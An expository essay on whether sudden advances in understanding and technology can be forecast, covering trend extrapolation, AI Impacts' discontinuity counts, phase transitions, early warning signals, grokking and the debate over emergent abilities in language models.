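# Forecasting sudden advances in understanding that trends do not show

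## Trends, jumps and phase transitions

Some advances in understanding come abruptly, after a long stretch in which little seems to change. The French mathematician Henri Poincaré described having an idea as he stepped onto a bus, with nothing in his earlier thoughts "seeming to have paved the way for it". In *An information-theoretic foreshadowing of mathematicians’ sudden insights*, Tabatabaeian, O’bi and colleagues (2025) studied whether such moments come without warning. They filmed mathematicians working alone at blackboards on problems from a hard undergraduate competition, and marked every moment at which someone exclaimed something like "Oh I see!". They found that over the two minutes or so before these exclamations, the way the mathematicians moved between the equations and drawings on the board became, on average, increasingly hard to predict from what they had just been doing.

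Similar changes happen on a larger scale. A science sometimes replaces a basic theory within a few years. Artificial neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote, sometimes acquire an ability late and quickly. Forecasts that extend past trends are likely to miss such changes, and researchers in several fields have looked for methods that might do better. Comparing those methods requires clear terms, because people often talk about "breakthroughs" and "tipping points" without distinguishing ideas that call for different kinds of forecast.

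### Trends and discontinuities

Trend extrapolation means fitting a curve to past values of a measure and extending it. If a record has grown by two units a year for decades, the forecaster expects about ten more units in the next five years. The method is easy to use because it needs no theory of why the measure grows, but this also limits it. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, notes that scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate a neural network's performance to its size, its data and the computation spent on it, may summarise behaviour without giving a complete causal mechanism. A fitted curve may therefore not show that the mechanism is about to change.

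A discontinuity is a new value far above what the past trend implied. The usual way to measure one comes from AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of historical technologies by a group that wanted to know whether AI might progress in jumps. Its unit is years of progress at the old rate. For a trend that grows by a steady amount each year, the calculation is:

size of discontinuity = (new value − last value) ÷ past yearly rate − years elapsed

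Suppose a trend had been rising by two units a year and stood at 600 units at the last data point, five years ago. A new invention now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units equals 100 years of progress at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. For an exponential trend, the same calculation works on the logarithm of the measure. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity of ten to a hundred years moderate and a longer one large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly lies outside it. It found ten events that were both large and robust.

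The number of years of progress a jump represents depends heavily on which trend the forecaster chooses. When the Eiffel Tower opened in 1889, it raised the height record from 169 to 300 metres. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in structure heights* puts this at about 10,000 years of progress compared with the tallest structures ever built, and 54 years compared with the tallest freestanding structures standing at the time. The all-time record had risen very slowly over the millennia. But several of the old record-holders were church spires that had since been damaged or lost, and the list of structures still standing includes a series of later cathedrals that competed for the title, so it shows a much faster recent rate of growth.

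### Phase transitions

A phase transition is a qualitative change in a system's behaviour caused by a small change in a driving condition. Cooling water from three degrees Celsius to one changes it little, but cooling it another two degrees, to minus one, normally turns it to ice. The slowly changing condition, here the temperature, is the control parameter. The order parameter is a quantity whose value shows which phase the system is in. For iron, physicists use magnetisation, which is zero above a certain temperature and nonzero below it. The vocabulary has spread well beyond physics. *Mastering Uncertainty* (2025) lists temperature, leverage (how far investors rely on borrowed money) and trust as control parameters that can push ecosystems, economies or social networks past a threshold.

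A phase transition can happen without a jump, even in the order parameter. The density of water changes abruptly when it boils, but the magnetisation of cooling iron grows smoothly from zero. Physicists call both phase transitions because the material behaves differently in kind on either side of the threshold. A steep curve is therefore weak evidence of a phase transition. Someone who claims one should explain what the phases are and what drives the system between them.

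Phase transitions are hard to forecast by extrapolating trends because, as *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, 2009) points out, a system's state may change little before the tipping point. The review describes several ways a system can undergo a large shift. A big outside force can push it a long way, even if it responds roughly in proportion to that force. Conditions can also drift slowly until the current state stops being stable, at which point a tiny further change sends the system into a different state. Where two stable states exist side by side, a chance disturbance can knock the system from one into the other. Early warning signals, measurable changes such as rising variance, tend to appear as a system nears a threshold. Many of them rest on critical slowing down, in which the system recovers ever more slowly from small disturbances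 as a stable state is about to disappear. These signals would not be expected when a big outside force alone causes the shift.

### One without the other

So a discontinuity is a departure from a measured trend, while a phase transition is a kind of mechanism. Either can occur alone.

The steamship *Great Eastern*, launched in the 1850s, is a good example of a jump without a phase transition. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that it weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, and puts it some 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size. The only explanation Grace could find is that its designer, the engineer Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought it would be good. It was a commercial failure, and nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. Nothing in the record suggests that ships in general had been approaching a threshold, so a statistical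 study of the ships of the 1840s would not have helped a forecaster much. It would have been more useful to ask what Brunel was planning and who was paying for it. The same is true when somebody builds a very tall tower by spending far more than anyone has spent before.

A phase transition can also be predictable. A northern lake freezes every winter, and a record of its freezing dates can run for a century without a surprise. People can forecast the freeze because they know the control parameter, temperature, and its critical value, and can watch the temperature approach it. But very pure, still water can stay liquid well below 0°C and then freeze suddenly when something disturbs it, so a thermometer shows when the water is cold enough to freeze but may not show exactly when it will.

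Some jumps in a trend are also phase transitions. Grace notes that for about a thousand years, explosives had between roughly half and twice the power of the same weight of TNT. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of the same weight of TNT. They depend on a chain reaction that needs a critical mass of material, so a physical threshold lay behind the jump.

Some jumps also come from a threshold in the measure itself. Aeroplanes improved step by step after 1903, but they could not enter the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, so the record jumped even though aviation had improved gradually. Anyone following the range of aeroplanes as well as the speed of ships could have seen this coming, which makes this kind of jump the most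 encouraging for forecasters.

### Four settings in which understanding changes

The smallest setting for a sudden advance is one person's insight. Researchers cannot observe understanding directly, so they rely on what people say, what they do and how they perform on tests. Self-reports are somewhat informative. In *Now I Get It!*, Barot, Chevalier and colleagues (2024) taught 56 people the concept of a geodesic, which extends the idea of a straight line to curved surfaces. Thirty-four reported a Eureka moment, and these moments were associated with learning the concept and applying it to new surfaces. The blackboard study adds a behavioural measure that does not depend on the person noticing anything.

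Measures of change in a scientific field include performance records, patterns of publication and citation, and what specialists say they believe. These can move at different times. Superconductors are materials that lose all electrical resistance when cold enough, and physicists took the theory of 1957 to rule out superconduction above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 researchers found it at around that temperature in a ceramic, where they had not expected it. According to Grace, this was surprising mostly for theoretical reasons, since the new temperature was not radically above the trend. The large jump, to over 90 kelvin, came a year later in a related material. Someone watching only the temperature record would have thought the second discovery was the important one, although the first had already upset what physicists believed was possible. The control parameter of a science is harder to identify,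 and talk of phase transitions in science should count as an analogy until someone does so.

Neural networks in training offer far better data. Training adjusts a network's weights, its internal numbers, in many small steps to reduce the loss, which measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Researchers can save a checkpoint, a copy of all the weights at one moment, and go back to it later to see what the network could do at that stage and how it did it. To compare finished models, they use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers.

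The best-known abrupt change in this setting is grokking, a network's late move from memorising its training examples to generalising. *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes how, on simple algorithmic tasks, accuracy on the training examples becomes nearly perfect while accuracy on unseen examples stays at the level of guessing, then suddenly jumps too. Researchers still dispute whether this is a phase transition in the strict sense. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises a mathematical model by Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel in which the network switches abruptly from a memorising state to a generalising state once the generalising state becomes the more stable of the two. *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition* (2026) treats grokking as a transition but cites other researchers who compare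 it to the slow relaxation of a glass. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) proposes the weight norm, a measure of the overall size of the weights, as the control parameter, and reports that it has a causal effect on how long the change takes. The same paper cites an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that some apparent jumps in AI ability come partly from how researchers score the answers, much as the Atlantic record jumped because of what was counted.

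The last setting is interpretability, where researchers try to understand what happens inside a neural network and why it produces its outputs. A network may learn to generalise before anyone knows how, and researchers may later work out the method from the same unchanged checkpoint. As in other scientific fields, forecasters can count papers and expert opinions, but interpretability researchers have unusual access to what they study, since anyone who holds the weights can inspect every number in the network. One way to measure progress is to alter an internal component and check whether the output changes as the proposed explanation predicts. It is less clear how to combine many such local successes into a single curve that a forecaster could extend.

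### What a useful warning must supply

A warning is of little use unless it specifies the event in advance. In *Early Warning Signals Appear Long Before Dropping Out* (2026), a study of students practising mathematics, about 14.5% of all the students showed warning signals in the first half of the data and never dropped out. If the event is dropping out, those signals were false alarms. But the paper treats many of them as genuine precursors because many of these students went through some other large change, with 58.9% of them improving their scores afterwards and 41.1% declining. That may well be right, and it fits the theory, in which a signal shows that the present state is unstable but not where the system will go next. But it is much too lenient as a test of forecasting, because almost any signal has a good chance of being counted as correct if scores may move in either direction and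 the threshold for a "large" change is, as the paper acknowledges, open to choice.

The second requirement is lead time, the interval between the warning and the event. The lead time needed depends on what the recipient wants to do. Two minutes would let a colleague decide not to interrupt the mathematician at the blackboard, but a laboratory preparing safeguards for a new AI ability would need far longer. Early warning signals are weak on this requirement even in theory. *Mastering Uncertainty* acknowledges that they can indicate that a shift is approaching without showing exactly when it will happen.

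A warning should also come with a probability, and calculating it requires the false-alarm rate, which is the share of cases without an event in which the method gives a warning anyway. Suppose an event happens in 20 out of 1,000 periods, and a method gives warning of 18 of them. If its false-alarm rate is 10%, it also gives a warning in 98 of the 980 periods without an event, so only 18 of its 116 warnings, or about 16%, are correct. If the false-alarm rate is 1% and the method still detects 18 events, about 65% of its warnings are correct.

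Published results often omit the false-alarm rate or give a figure that only resembles it. The 14.5% in the dropout study is a share of all students, whereas the false-alarm rate would be a share of those who stayed. The blackboard study shows that a signal exists by comparing average behaviour around known insights with behaviour at other times, but a forecaster would also need to know how often the same rise in unpredictability occurs without an insight following. Forecasters can't simply borrow a rate from another field, either. Boettiger, Ross and Hastings (2013), in *Early warning signals*, caution that a pattern that indicates danger in some systems indicates the opposite in others. The rate therefore has to come from similar cases, and there may be very few of those for a sudden advance in understanding.

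## Why an extrapolated trend can miss a jump

Extending a trend gives a good forecast if the process behind the past values stays the same and the measure responds to it. Before a jump, one of these conditions can fail without showing in the curve. The measure may be stuck at zero, the early data may fit many curves, a smooth total may hide abrupt changes in its parts, or the cause of the jump may lie outside the data. Some of the best-documented examples come from language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Developers have built them at many sizes and published their scores.

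### A measure stuck at zero

Four successive language models might each be ten times better than the last at some kind of question, going from one correct answer in 10,000 to one in ten. On a test of 100 of these questions, they would typically score 0, 0, 1 and 10, so the improvement from the first model to the second would not show. A test of 100,000 questions would show steady growth, with about 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 correct answers.

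A bigger test helps only if the model sometimes succeeds. If it never does, its scores are equally consistent with the next model succeeding and with no model ever succeeding. Multiple-choice tests have the same problem when a model scores no better than guessing. OpenAI's GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters (adjustable weights), did no better than guessing on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that its design or training objective might be responsible, and proposed trying a different kind of model. But the scores were also consistent with GPT-3 being too small. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) report in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that Google's PaLM later rose above chance at 540 billion parameters without any major change of the kind GPT-3's developers had suggested.

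### Many curves through the same early points

Many quantities grow slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach a ceiling. The standard formula for such an S-shaped curve is:

y = K ÷ (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here K is the ceiling, r is the growth rate, and m is the turning point, the time when the curve is steepest and y is half of K. Long before the turning point, the curve is approximately y = K·e^(−rm) × e^(rt), which is exponential growth. A forecaster can therefore estimate r from early data, but not K and m separately, because a high ceiling with a late turning point gives almost the same early values as a low ceiling with an early one.

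Two curves both start near 1 and roughly double every year at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other 1,000. In years 0, 1 and 2, the values are 0.99, 1.96 and 3.85 for the lower curve, and 1.00, 2.00 and 3.98 for the higher. A measurement error of a few per cent would hide the difference. In year 10, the values are 91 and 506.

Even when the ceiling is known, as with a test score that cannot exceed 100%, the estimated turning point depends on small early differences. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 1%, and its successor a year later gets 2 questions right out of 100. Taken at face value, these figures put the 50% mark about six and a half years after the first model. But the successor could easily get that score with a true rate of 4%, which would put the 50% mark about three years after the first model, or with a rate of 1.2%, which would put it about 25 years after.

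### Abrupt parts inside a smooth total

If each of a thousand children learns to ride a bicycle in a single afternoon, and those afternoons are spread over several years, the share who can ride rises smoothly. Extrapolating the curve gives a good estimate of next year's total, but it can't predict which afternoon a particular child will learn.

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that neural networks learn in a similar way. They wanted to explain why the average loss of language models falls smoothly as the models grow, while particular abilities seem to arrive all at once. Their model rests on three hypotheses:

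- Knowledge and skills come in separate units, or "quanta", and a network has either learned a unit or not.
- Some units reduce the loss more than others, and networks learn the most useful ones first.
- The frequency with which predictions need each unit follows a power law. The k-th unit matters in a share of predictions proportional to 1/k^(α+1), where α is a positive constant.

The smooth curve comes from adding up the skills that a network still lacks. Suppose that the loss on a prediction is b if the network lacks the relevant skill and a if it has it. Once the network has learned the first n skills, its average loss is approximately:

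average loss = a + constant × (b − a) × n^(−α)

If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, n is proportional to the size of the network, so the avoidable part of the loss falls as a power of size. Researchers observe this pattern. Under the same formula, a single skill has little effect on the average loss. If α is 1, a network that has learned 1,000 skills reduces its remaining avoidable loss by only about 0.1% when it learns the next one, even though it has gone from lacking that skill to having it.

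Michaud and colleagues checked that this could happen by building a task out of 500 subtasks, some of which came up far more often than others. In each subtask, a small network had to determine whether the number of ones at three particular positions in a string of 100 binary digits was odd or even. The loss on each subtask stayed level for a while and then dropped, at different times for different subtasks, while the average loss fell smoothly. They had designed the data to satisfy their hypotheses, so this result shows only that the mechanism can work. Their evidence from real language models was mixed. The loss on some tokens fell abruptly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes, which fits the theory only if most predictions draw on several skills.

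*Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the quantization model accurately predicts how the loss falls with the number of parameters, but usually underestimates how fast it falls with the number of training steps. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the model to derive a scaling law for training on limited text, where repeating the text does not supply the rare skills missing from it. More direct evidence of hidden jumps comes from a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, cited in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026), which split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that the average had obscured. A smooth loss curve is therefore poor evidence that individual abilities will arrive smoothly.

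### A cause outside the data

Suppose a test score has risen by two points a year and now stands at 30. Extending the trend gives 32 for next year. Then developers introduce a new training method, and next year's score is 60. That is 28 points above the forecast, or 14 years of progress at the earlier rate. Fitting the earlier scores more carefully would not have predicted the jump, because none of the earlier models used the method.

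In *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2025) describes how language models' performance in mathematics rose abruptly after developers began to let them use much more computation on a problem before answering. Erdil also reproduces a 2016 table in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI systems could do. The table does not mention question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming or mathematics, which were among the most prominent abilities of AI by 2025.

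A new method can be easy to dismiss. Chain-of-thought prompting gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. Wei and colleagues report that it did better than ordinary prompting only in models with around 100 billion parameters. A researcher who tried it on small models could reasonably have concluded that it didn't work.

Changes in the training data can have similar effects. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes experiments in which Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Below a critical share of biographies, a model memorised almost nothing from them, even after training on each fact thousands of times. A curve fitted only to models below that share would not have indicated how much a model could memorise from a mixture with slightly more biographies.

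### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued since 2022 about how many of the jumps in language models' abilities are real. Wei and colleagues called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. On one set of arithmetic problems, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training computation, then improved sharply at 13 billion parameters. Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

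A simple calculation shows why the answer might depend on the scoring. Suppose a problem takes ten steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent. The whole answer is then correct with probability p^10:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole answer |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.001 |
| 0.70 | 0.03 |
| 0.80 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.35 |
| 0.95 | 0.60 |

When the model's accuracy on each step rises from 0.50 to 0.70, a large improvement, its score on a test that grades only whole answers barely changes. The score rises more than fivefold when per-step accuracy goes from 0.80 to 0.95.

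In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that this kind of scoring had produced many of the reported jumps. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by counting how many tokens of each answer would need changing, the models improved smoothly with size. Even under the strict score, the small models did better than chance once there were many more test questions. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests from which many of the examples had come, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, one that requires an exact match and one that gives credit only if the model ranks the correct option first. They also created similar jumps in image-processing networks by choosing a harsh score. They claimed only that some of the reported abilities seemed to come from the analysis, and did not rule out emergent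 abilities in language models.

A forecaster who can measure success at each step may be able to predict a rise in the final score. But the forecaster must also know how the steps combine, and real errors are not independent. The jump still matters in practice, because a computer program with one wrong step in ten may not run at all. Wei and colleagues had already warned that strict scoring can hide gradual progress. They added that this did not explain jumps on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right, or show at what model size a jump would occur.

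Critics of the reply have questioned its choice of scores. Berti and colleagues point out that if a model gives 2724 as the sum of 4237 and 5487, its answer has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. A score that treats this answer as nearly correct may measure resemblance to the right answer more than skill at addition. The choice of score can therefore produce a smooth curve just as it can produce an abrupt one.

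Other researchers looked for jumps that remain when the score registers small improvements. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and gave them 12 tests. On four of these, two sets of exam questions and two of school mathematics problems, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions they also used a score of this kind, the probability that the model gave to the correct option, and the threshold remained. Scores climbed gradually once the models had passed it, so these results show a bend in the curve more than a jump. A forecaster with data from only the flat part would still find the bend hard to predict.

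Zhao notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that both explanations can be true at once, since a model may gradually learn the parts of a skill, combine them into a new mechanism, and then take a test scored only as pass or fail.

Chance may also determine which models make the jump. Researchers usually train one model at each size, but training starts from random weights, and different starting weights can lead to different results. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small networks on addition from hundreds of random starts at each size. At many sizes, the networks fell into two clusters, those that had learned to add numbers longer than any in training and those that had not. The share that had learned to do so mostly rose gradually with size.

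Suppose models of four increasing sizes have a 10%, 40%, 70% and 95% chance of success. If a developer trains one model of each size, the most likely result is two failures followed by two successes, and the developer may conclude that a sharp threshold lies between the second and third sizes. If the developer repeated the experiment, the threshold could appear somewhere else. If large models behave this way, a forecast should extrapolate the probability of success, which a developer cannot estimate from a single training run at each size.

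Zhao and colleagues retrained a language model 80 times and also found two clusters of results, even when they measured its loss. To save money, they randomized only its final layers before each run. The clusters differed mainly in whether the model had relearned how to answer in multiple-choice format, so this is weaker evidence about harder abilities.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tracked language models of five sizes through ordinary training, with ten random starts per size. On a task that required repeating part of an earlier sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very small, then rose sharply between two consecutive checkpoints. The timing of the jump varied between random starts. It came earlier on average in larger models, and some of the small ones never showed it. The jump is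 hard to attribute to the scoring method, because a probability can rise gradually. However, the models were small, and the main tests each used a single example, which makes the change look sharper than an average over many examples would.

Berti and colleagues describe an analysis by Sun and Wang of two collections of publicly available models, one with 1,186 models and the other with 4,569. None of the 12 broad benchmarks in the analysis had a sharp transition. This need not conflict with the results of Baherwani and colleagues. A benchmark with hundreds of questions averages over many skills, and a large collection of models averages over many ways of training, so an abrupt change in one skill, or under one way of training, might not show up in the average.

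*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the choice of score explains only some of the reported jumps, since researchers have also seen sharp changes in continuous scores, in the loss on individual examples and inside networks during training. It leaves open which changes in behaviour reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms. The original claim that jumps are unpredictable therefore holds only in part. A forecaster who sees a jump should first check the scoring, the size of the test and the number of training runs.

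### Where extrapolation works

The case for extrapolation is strongest for aggregate measures such as loss. Wei and colleagues, who did most to publicise the jumps, also note that the scaling curves for loss hold over more than seven orders of magnitude. Loss also helps predict test scores. In the experiments by Du and colleagues, scores on eight of the 12 tests improved smoothly from the start as loss fell, and models of different sizes with the same loss had almost the same scores. Scores on the other four tests became much more regular once the models had passed the threshold. For a broad average, or for an ability that models already have to some degree, a simple curve may be hard to beat.

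This relationship has limits. Du and colleagues kept the training text and model design fixed. Berti and colleagues cite work by Elhady and colleagues in which, after a shift in the kind of data involved, two models predicted text equally well but differed greatly in their abilities.

Erdil similarly argues that extrapolation is often the more reliable way to predict progress on tasks that AI can already do at a minimal level, but that it does badly on tasks AI cannot do at all. Erdil expects most of AI's future economic value to come from tasks it cannot yet do, so a forecaster who only extrapolates will tend to underestimate its effects. One of Erdil's examples is an influential 2013 economics paper by Frey and Osborne, which assumed that computers could do only what a programmer could spell out in rules. Deep learning soon proved this wrong. But the example is little evidence of how well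 fitted curves perform, because Frey and Osborne did not fit one and instead made the broader mistake of assuming that future AI would resemble the AI of their own time.

For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil suggests reasoning from the human brain, which proves that a system with its resources can do them. On this view, AI developers already have enough computing power and, for most tasks, enough data, but their algorithms are worse than the brain's. Erdil assumes that the computation needed to find algorithms as good as the brain's is equally likely to lie at any order of magnitude between what people have already used, perhaps 10^30 operations, and an upper limit of 10^45 based on evolution. A thousandfold increase by 2030 would cover three of those 15 orders of magnitude, giving a 20% chance of finding the algorithms by then. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then argues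 that the probability should be significantly higher than 10% because developers can make up for worse algorithms with more computation.

The method's answer depends almost entirely on the assumption that every order of magnitude is equally likely, and no past data can test that assumption. Still, the method can give an answer when all the scores are near zero. Erdil notes that a straight line through such scores might put success decades or even centuries away.

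## How often technological trends have jumped

Forecasters who can't see a jump coming in a trend can still check how often similar trends have jumped. That frequency is a base rate, a starting probability to adjust as evidence about the particular case comes in. The AI Impacts investigation is the most detailed attempt to find a base rate for technology. It measures the size of a jump by how many years the same progress would have taken at the old rate.

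### How AI Impacts counted

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* describes how the researchers gathered around ninety suggested examples of discontinuous progress from Facebook, Quora, a bounty on their own website and a Google Images search for abrupt-looking graphs. For the suggestions they pursued, they then looked for a measure with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could clean in a day.

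They then estimated a past rate of progress at each data point. They assumed that growth was linear or exponential unless it was very clearly something else, and averaged the rate over whatever earlier period seemed relevant. If progress sped up, they generally waited for two fast steps in a row before accepting the faster rate as the new trend.

The size of a jump depends on whether the forecaster treats past growth as linear or exponential. If growth has been a steady two units a year, a rise from 600 to 800 units in five years is a discontinuity of 95 years. If growth has been exponential, at about a third of a per cent a year, the same rise is a discontinuity of about 81 years. Because the calculation subtracts the elapsed time, a record that stays unchanged for a century and then rises exactly to the trend line does not count as a jump.

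This example, at 95 years, is just short of the 100 needed for a "large" discontinuity. A researcher judged each case individually, without a formula, to decide whether the earlier trend was clear enough for the discontinuity to count as "robust".

AI Impacts examined 38 trends in about 21 areas and found 88 discontinuities, each a jump equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate. Only 14 were large and robust, and ten events produced all 14, because one event can move several trends. Twelve of the 38 trends had at least one large, robust discontinuity. On average, 1.4% of new data points in a trend were discontinuities of this kind, and each trend averaged about 0.001 of them per year. At that rate, someone following 100 trends would expect to see one every ten years.

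### Three large jumps

Nuclear weapons put the energy of explosives per unit weight about 7,000 years ahead of the past trend, according to AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*. Other curves fitted to the past data still gave more than 3,000 years. The case study attributes the jump mainly to the large gap between the energies of chemical and nuclear reactions, rather than to the critical mass that a chain reaction needs. Nuclear weapons may not have made explosive energy any cheaper. Early nuclear bombs cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent in 2014 dollars, excluding development, while TNT cost about $10,500 a ton. The comparison is rough because the TNT figure leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

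The telegraph jump also depends on the measure. Until 1858, the fastest way to send a message from New York to London was by ship, which took over a week. The first Atlantic cable carried a 98-word message in about 16 hours. For a 140-character message, AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic message speed* calculates discontinuities of 2,085 years for this cable, which soon failed, and 1,335 years for its replacement in 1866. Grace points out that in 1858 a ship would still have been faster for messages longer than about 1,400 words. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in telecommunications performance* (2020) uses a broader measure, the capacity of a link multiplied by its length, and finds no jump of more than ten years between 1840 and 2015.

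The highest known superconducting temperature had been rising by about 0.41 kelvin a year. It then rose from 35 kelvin in 1986 to 93 in 1987, a gain of 58 kelvin that would have taken about 141 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* therefore lists a discontinuity of 140 years, and reports that the average rate afterwards was 5.7 kelvin a year.

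Grace found the same combination of a jump and a change of pace in many other trends. Fifteen of the 38 trends had a relatively sharp change in their growth rate, and in 14 of these at least one such change coincided with a discontinuity. If this pattern is real, a jump is a sign that more fast progress may follow, though Grace describes it as a quick observation that needs checking. The fast progress also may not last. Researchers passed 130 kelvin within seven years of the 1986 discovery, but Argonne National Laboratory's *Superconducting temperature record set at ordinary pressures* reports that the record without extreme pressure then stood for more than 30 years.

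### Famous advances that were not jumps

Some celebrated advances departed little from earlier trends. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet greatly reduced the error rate in ImageNet, a contest in labelling photographs, and helped start the boom in deep learning. AI Impacts estimated that it was only a few years ahead of the trend. But the earlier trend consisted of just two years of contest results, so the estimate is weak evidence that progress in image recognition was smooth.

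The chess data are much better. AI Impacts followed the best program's Elo rating, a measure of playing strength based on game results, from 1984 to 2018. No point was ten years ahead of the trend. Grace describes the curve as so smooth that a point four years ahead, in 2008, stands out.

American deaths from syphilis fell steeply around the time penicillin was introduced, but penicillin did not produce a jump in the trend. The fastest fall came slightly before doctors could plausibly have been using it widely, and an earlier drug was already about as effective, though much more unpleasant to take. Particle accelerators also improved fairly smoothly on all three measures AI Impacts checked.

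### What the counts can support

AI Impacts went looking for jumps, so its figure of 32% of trends with a large, robust discontinuity is not an estimate for technology in general. AI Impacts calls it something like an upper bound. For a less biased figure, Sempere (2020) took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology in *A prior for technological discontinuities* and judged, mostly from their Wikipedia articles, that 12 had seen "big" discontinuities. Sempere guessed that about a third of these would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives four out of 50, or roughly 10%. Among the technologies that jumped, the average wait was 88 years, counting from 1750 or from the technology's beginning if that was later. This suggests that a technology that will jump at some point has about a 1% chance of doing so each year, and an arbitrary technology about 0.1%.

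That matches the AI Impacts average, but the two estimates are not independent, since Sempere took the one-third figure from AI Impacts' results. Sempere's ratings may also have been generous. A commenter from the AI Impacts project replied that, of the eight technologies in both studies, Sempere had rated seven as plausibly big jumps, while AI Impacts had found discontinuities in three.

Missing data can also create apparent jumps, because a gap in the records of a fast-improving field can make several ordinary steps look like one big one. Park and Magee (2016), in *Quantitative identification of technological discontinuities using simulation modeling*, argued that no earlier work had demonstrated a statistically reliable jump in performance. AI Impacts suspected that missing data explained why two early cotton gins seemed to be more than a thousand years ahead of their time. Missing data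 is a much less likely explanation for the jump with nuclear weapons, because the researchers checked that no stronger explosive had come just before them.

The result also depends on the curve. Royal Navy line-of-battle ships grew ever faster between 1637 and 1876, and AI Impacts' *Historic trends in ship size* finds eleven jumps of more than ten years in their tonnage if the growth was linear and then exponential. But another curve also fits:

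tonnage = (1 ÷ (c × year + d))^(1/3)

Here c and d are constants, with c negative, so the denominator shrinks and the predicted tonnage rises towards infinity in about 1869. With this curve, none of the eleven jumps exceeds ten years. The *Great Eastern*, the giant steamship of 1858, is 416 years ahead of the exponential trend but only 11 years ahead of this one. No ship built that year could be further ahead, because the curve predicts ships of every size by 1869. *Discontinuous progress in technological trends*, a separate study by Sempere, gives a figure of 41 years, based on how long it took for someone to build a longer ship.

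The steeper curve does not rule out real jumps, because the researchers chose it after seeing the data. It would also have been a very poor forecast for the 1870s, since nobody built a larger ship for about forty years. But the number of jumps depends partly on what the researchers count as normal growth.

The kind of measure matters too. AI Impacts distinguished features, such as a ship's size, from measures of performance, which come closer to the purpose of the work. It also separated measures of usable products from technical ones:

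| Kind of measure | Trends | Jumps of over ten years | Trends with a jump of 100 years or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product features, such as ship size | 16 | 73 | 11 |
| Technical features, such as light intensity | 8 | 8 | 3 |
| Product performance, such as cotton cleaned per worker per day | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Others | 8 | 5 | 1 |

AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* suggests a reason for the difference. When people care a great deal about a measure, they search hard for improvements and find many small ones, so progress is smoother. A less important feature can go unimproved until somebody has a reason to work on it. Nuclear weapons fit this explanation, since buyers of explosives care about cost even more than weight. However, the 16 product features are not independent tests, because several are overlapping lists of tall structures, and a single pyramid counts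 as a jump in three of them.

Even a reliable base rate would be hard to apply to AI, because the historical data can't show whether to use the rate per data point or the rate per year. In a field that sets ten records a year, 1.4% per data point implies about a 13% chance of a large jump each year, while the yearly rate implies 0.1%. At 0.1%, most warnings from even a fairly accurate alarm would be false.

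A fast trend also needs a much bigger jump to meet the definition of "large". A century of progress at 0.41 kelvin a year is 41 kelvin, but for a quantity that doubles every year it is a factor of about 10^30. One commenter on Sempere's essay considered a secret trillion-dollar AI project with 10,000 times the budget of the largest projects of 2020. AI developers were then increasing their use of computing power so fast that the project would have been slightly less than four years ahead of the trend. An advance in AI could therefore astonish people without being even a ten-year discontinuity.

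### Concepts and engineering

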